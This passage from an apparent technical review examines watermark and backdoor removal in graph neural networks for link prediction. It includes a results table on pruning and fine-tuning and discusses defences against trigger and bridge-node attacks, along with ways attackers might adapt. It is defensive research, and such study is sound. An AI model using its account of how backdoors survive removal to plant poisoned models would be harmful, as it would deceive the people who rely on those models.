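The main measure is the watermark AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random trigger pair whose inverted answer is "linked" above one whose inverted answer is "unlinked". A clean model usually ranks them the other way round, so its watermark AUC is far below 50%. Bachina and colleagues count the watermark as present if the model's watermark AUC is above a threshold set between the values for clean and watermarked models.

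Only eight of 147 attempts to remove the watermark from a GCN counted as successes, across 21 removal methods on each of seven graphs. But the threshold that decides success can be very low. The table shows the watermark AUC and then the ordinary AUC, in percent, after pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) and after pruning followed by fine-tuning (further training on clean data).

| Graph | Links | Watermarked model | 80% of weights pruned | Pruned, then all layers fine-tuned | Threshold |
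|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic | 2,126 | 100 / 88.3 | 71.3 / 78.5 | 63.3 / 85.2 | 49.7 |
| Worm neurons | 2,148 | 100 / 86.9 | 70.3 / 75.4 | 62.5 / 74.7 | 50.7 |
| Network scientists | 2,742 | 99.8 / 96.6 | 85.6 / 91.3 | 92.2 / 87.8 | 64.8 |
| Power grid | 6,594 | 99.0 / 98.9 | 55.0 / 92.4 | 68.0 / 97.0 | 52.3 |
| Yeast proteins | 11,693 | 100 / 91.5 | 74.6 / 80.5 | 81.7 / 87.5 | 42.4 |
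| Protein interactions | 76,584 | 100 / 94.7 | 31.2 / 90.1 | 45.4 / 93.9 | 32.8 |
| Astrophysicists | 198,110 | 100 / 98.1 | 42.0 / 84.4 | 17.0 / 98.5 | 10.0 |

In the graph of astrophysicists, the watermark counts as surviving because its AUC of 17.0% is above the 10.0% threshold. This may be enough to prove ownership, but the backdoor is useless to an attacker because the model now ranks the trigger pairs correctly in 83% of comparisons. The model's ordinary AUC is also slightly higher than it was before the removal.

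The watermark survived fine-tuning better on small graphs, possibly because there was less clean data to fine-tune on. Fine-tuning used half of the test set, or about 5% of the links, which is roughly 9,900 links in the astrophysicist network and only 107 in the worm neuron network. A defender with more clean data might be better able to remove the watermark on small graphs.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which layers the defender retrains. With GraphSAGE as the encoder and no pruning, fine-tuning only the last layer left the watermark AUC at 99% or more on all seven graphs. Fine-tuning every layer reduced it to 19.7% on the astrophysicist graph and 39.9% on the protein-interaction graph, while the ordinary AUC fell by less than a percentage point. On the yeast graph, however, the watermark AUC stayed at 99.4%.

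Model extraction, in which someone trains a copy on the watermarked model's outputs, was worse at removing the watermark. On GCNs, it failed on all seven graphs, whether the copy was trained on probabilities or yes-or-no answers. This is surprising, because it isn't obvious why a copy trained only on answers about ordinary pairs would learn to respond to a secret vector. The result would be easier to explain if the copies started from the watermarked weights or still used the watermarked graph, but Bachina and colleagues don't discuss this.

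### Removing the published triggers

These results may not carry over to the attacks on link prediction, where the shared node's backdoor could well survive both pruning and fine-tuning. Pruning deletes small weights, but this backdoor should depend on unusually large weights in the rows for rare words. Fine-tuning on clean links would hardly change those rows, because so few nodes have the words.

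A more direct remedy would be to delete the rarest features before training, or to set their input weights to zero in a trained model. On Cora, removing the rarest 1% of words would discard less than 1% of all word occurrences, so it should do little harm to ordinary predictions. An attacker who expected this could use slightly more common words, but those appear in more of the dataset's papers, so the backdoor would be harder to plant without side effects. Nobody has reported a test of this defence.

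A defender who has the training graph can delete the trigger nodes and retrain, but this doesn't always remove the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues removed only the nodes that PRAETORIAN had flagged and retrained normally, the average ASR was still 66.1%. Some poisoned nodes remained in the graph, and some triggers may have worked without any poisoning. The defense became effective when they trained the model to reject the flagged patterns.

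Even perfect removal of the backdoor would do little against bridge nodes, because they already work on about 80% of target pairs in a clean model. The defender has to act when the model scores a pair. The defender could compute the score several times, leaving out a different common neighbour each time, and keep the lowest result. A single bridge would then have no effect on the final score. However, this would also lower the scores of genuine links that depend on one common neighbour, which could be a serious problem in a graph as sparse as Citeseer, and an attacker could respond by attaching two bridges. Alternatively, the defender could exclude new nodes until someone has checked them, which is more practical in a citation database than in a shop where customers open accounts every minute.
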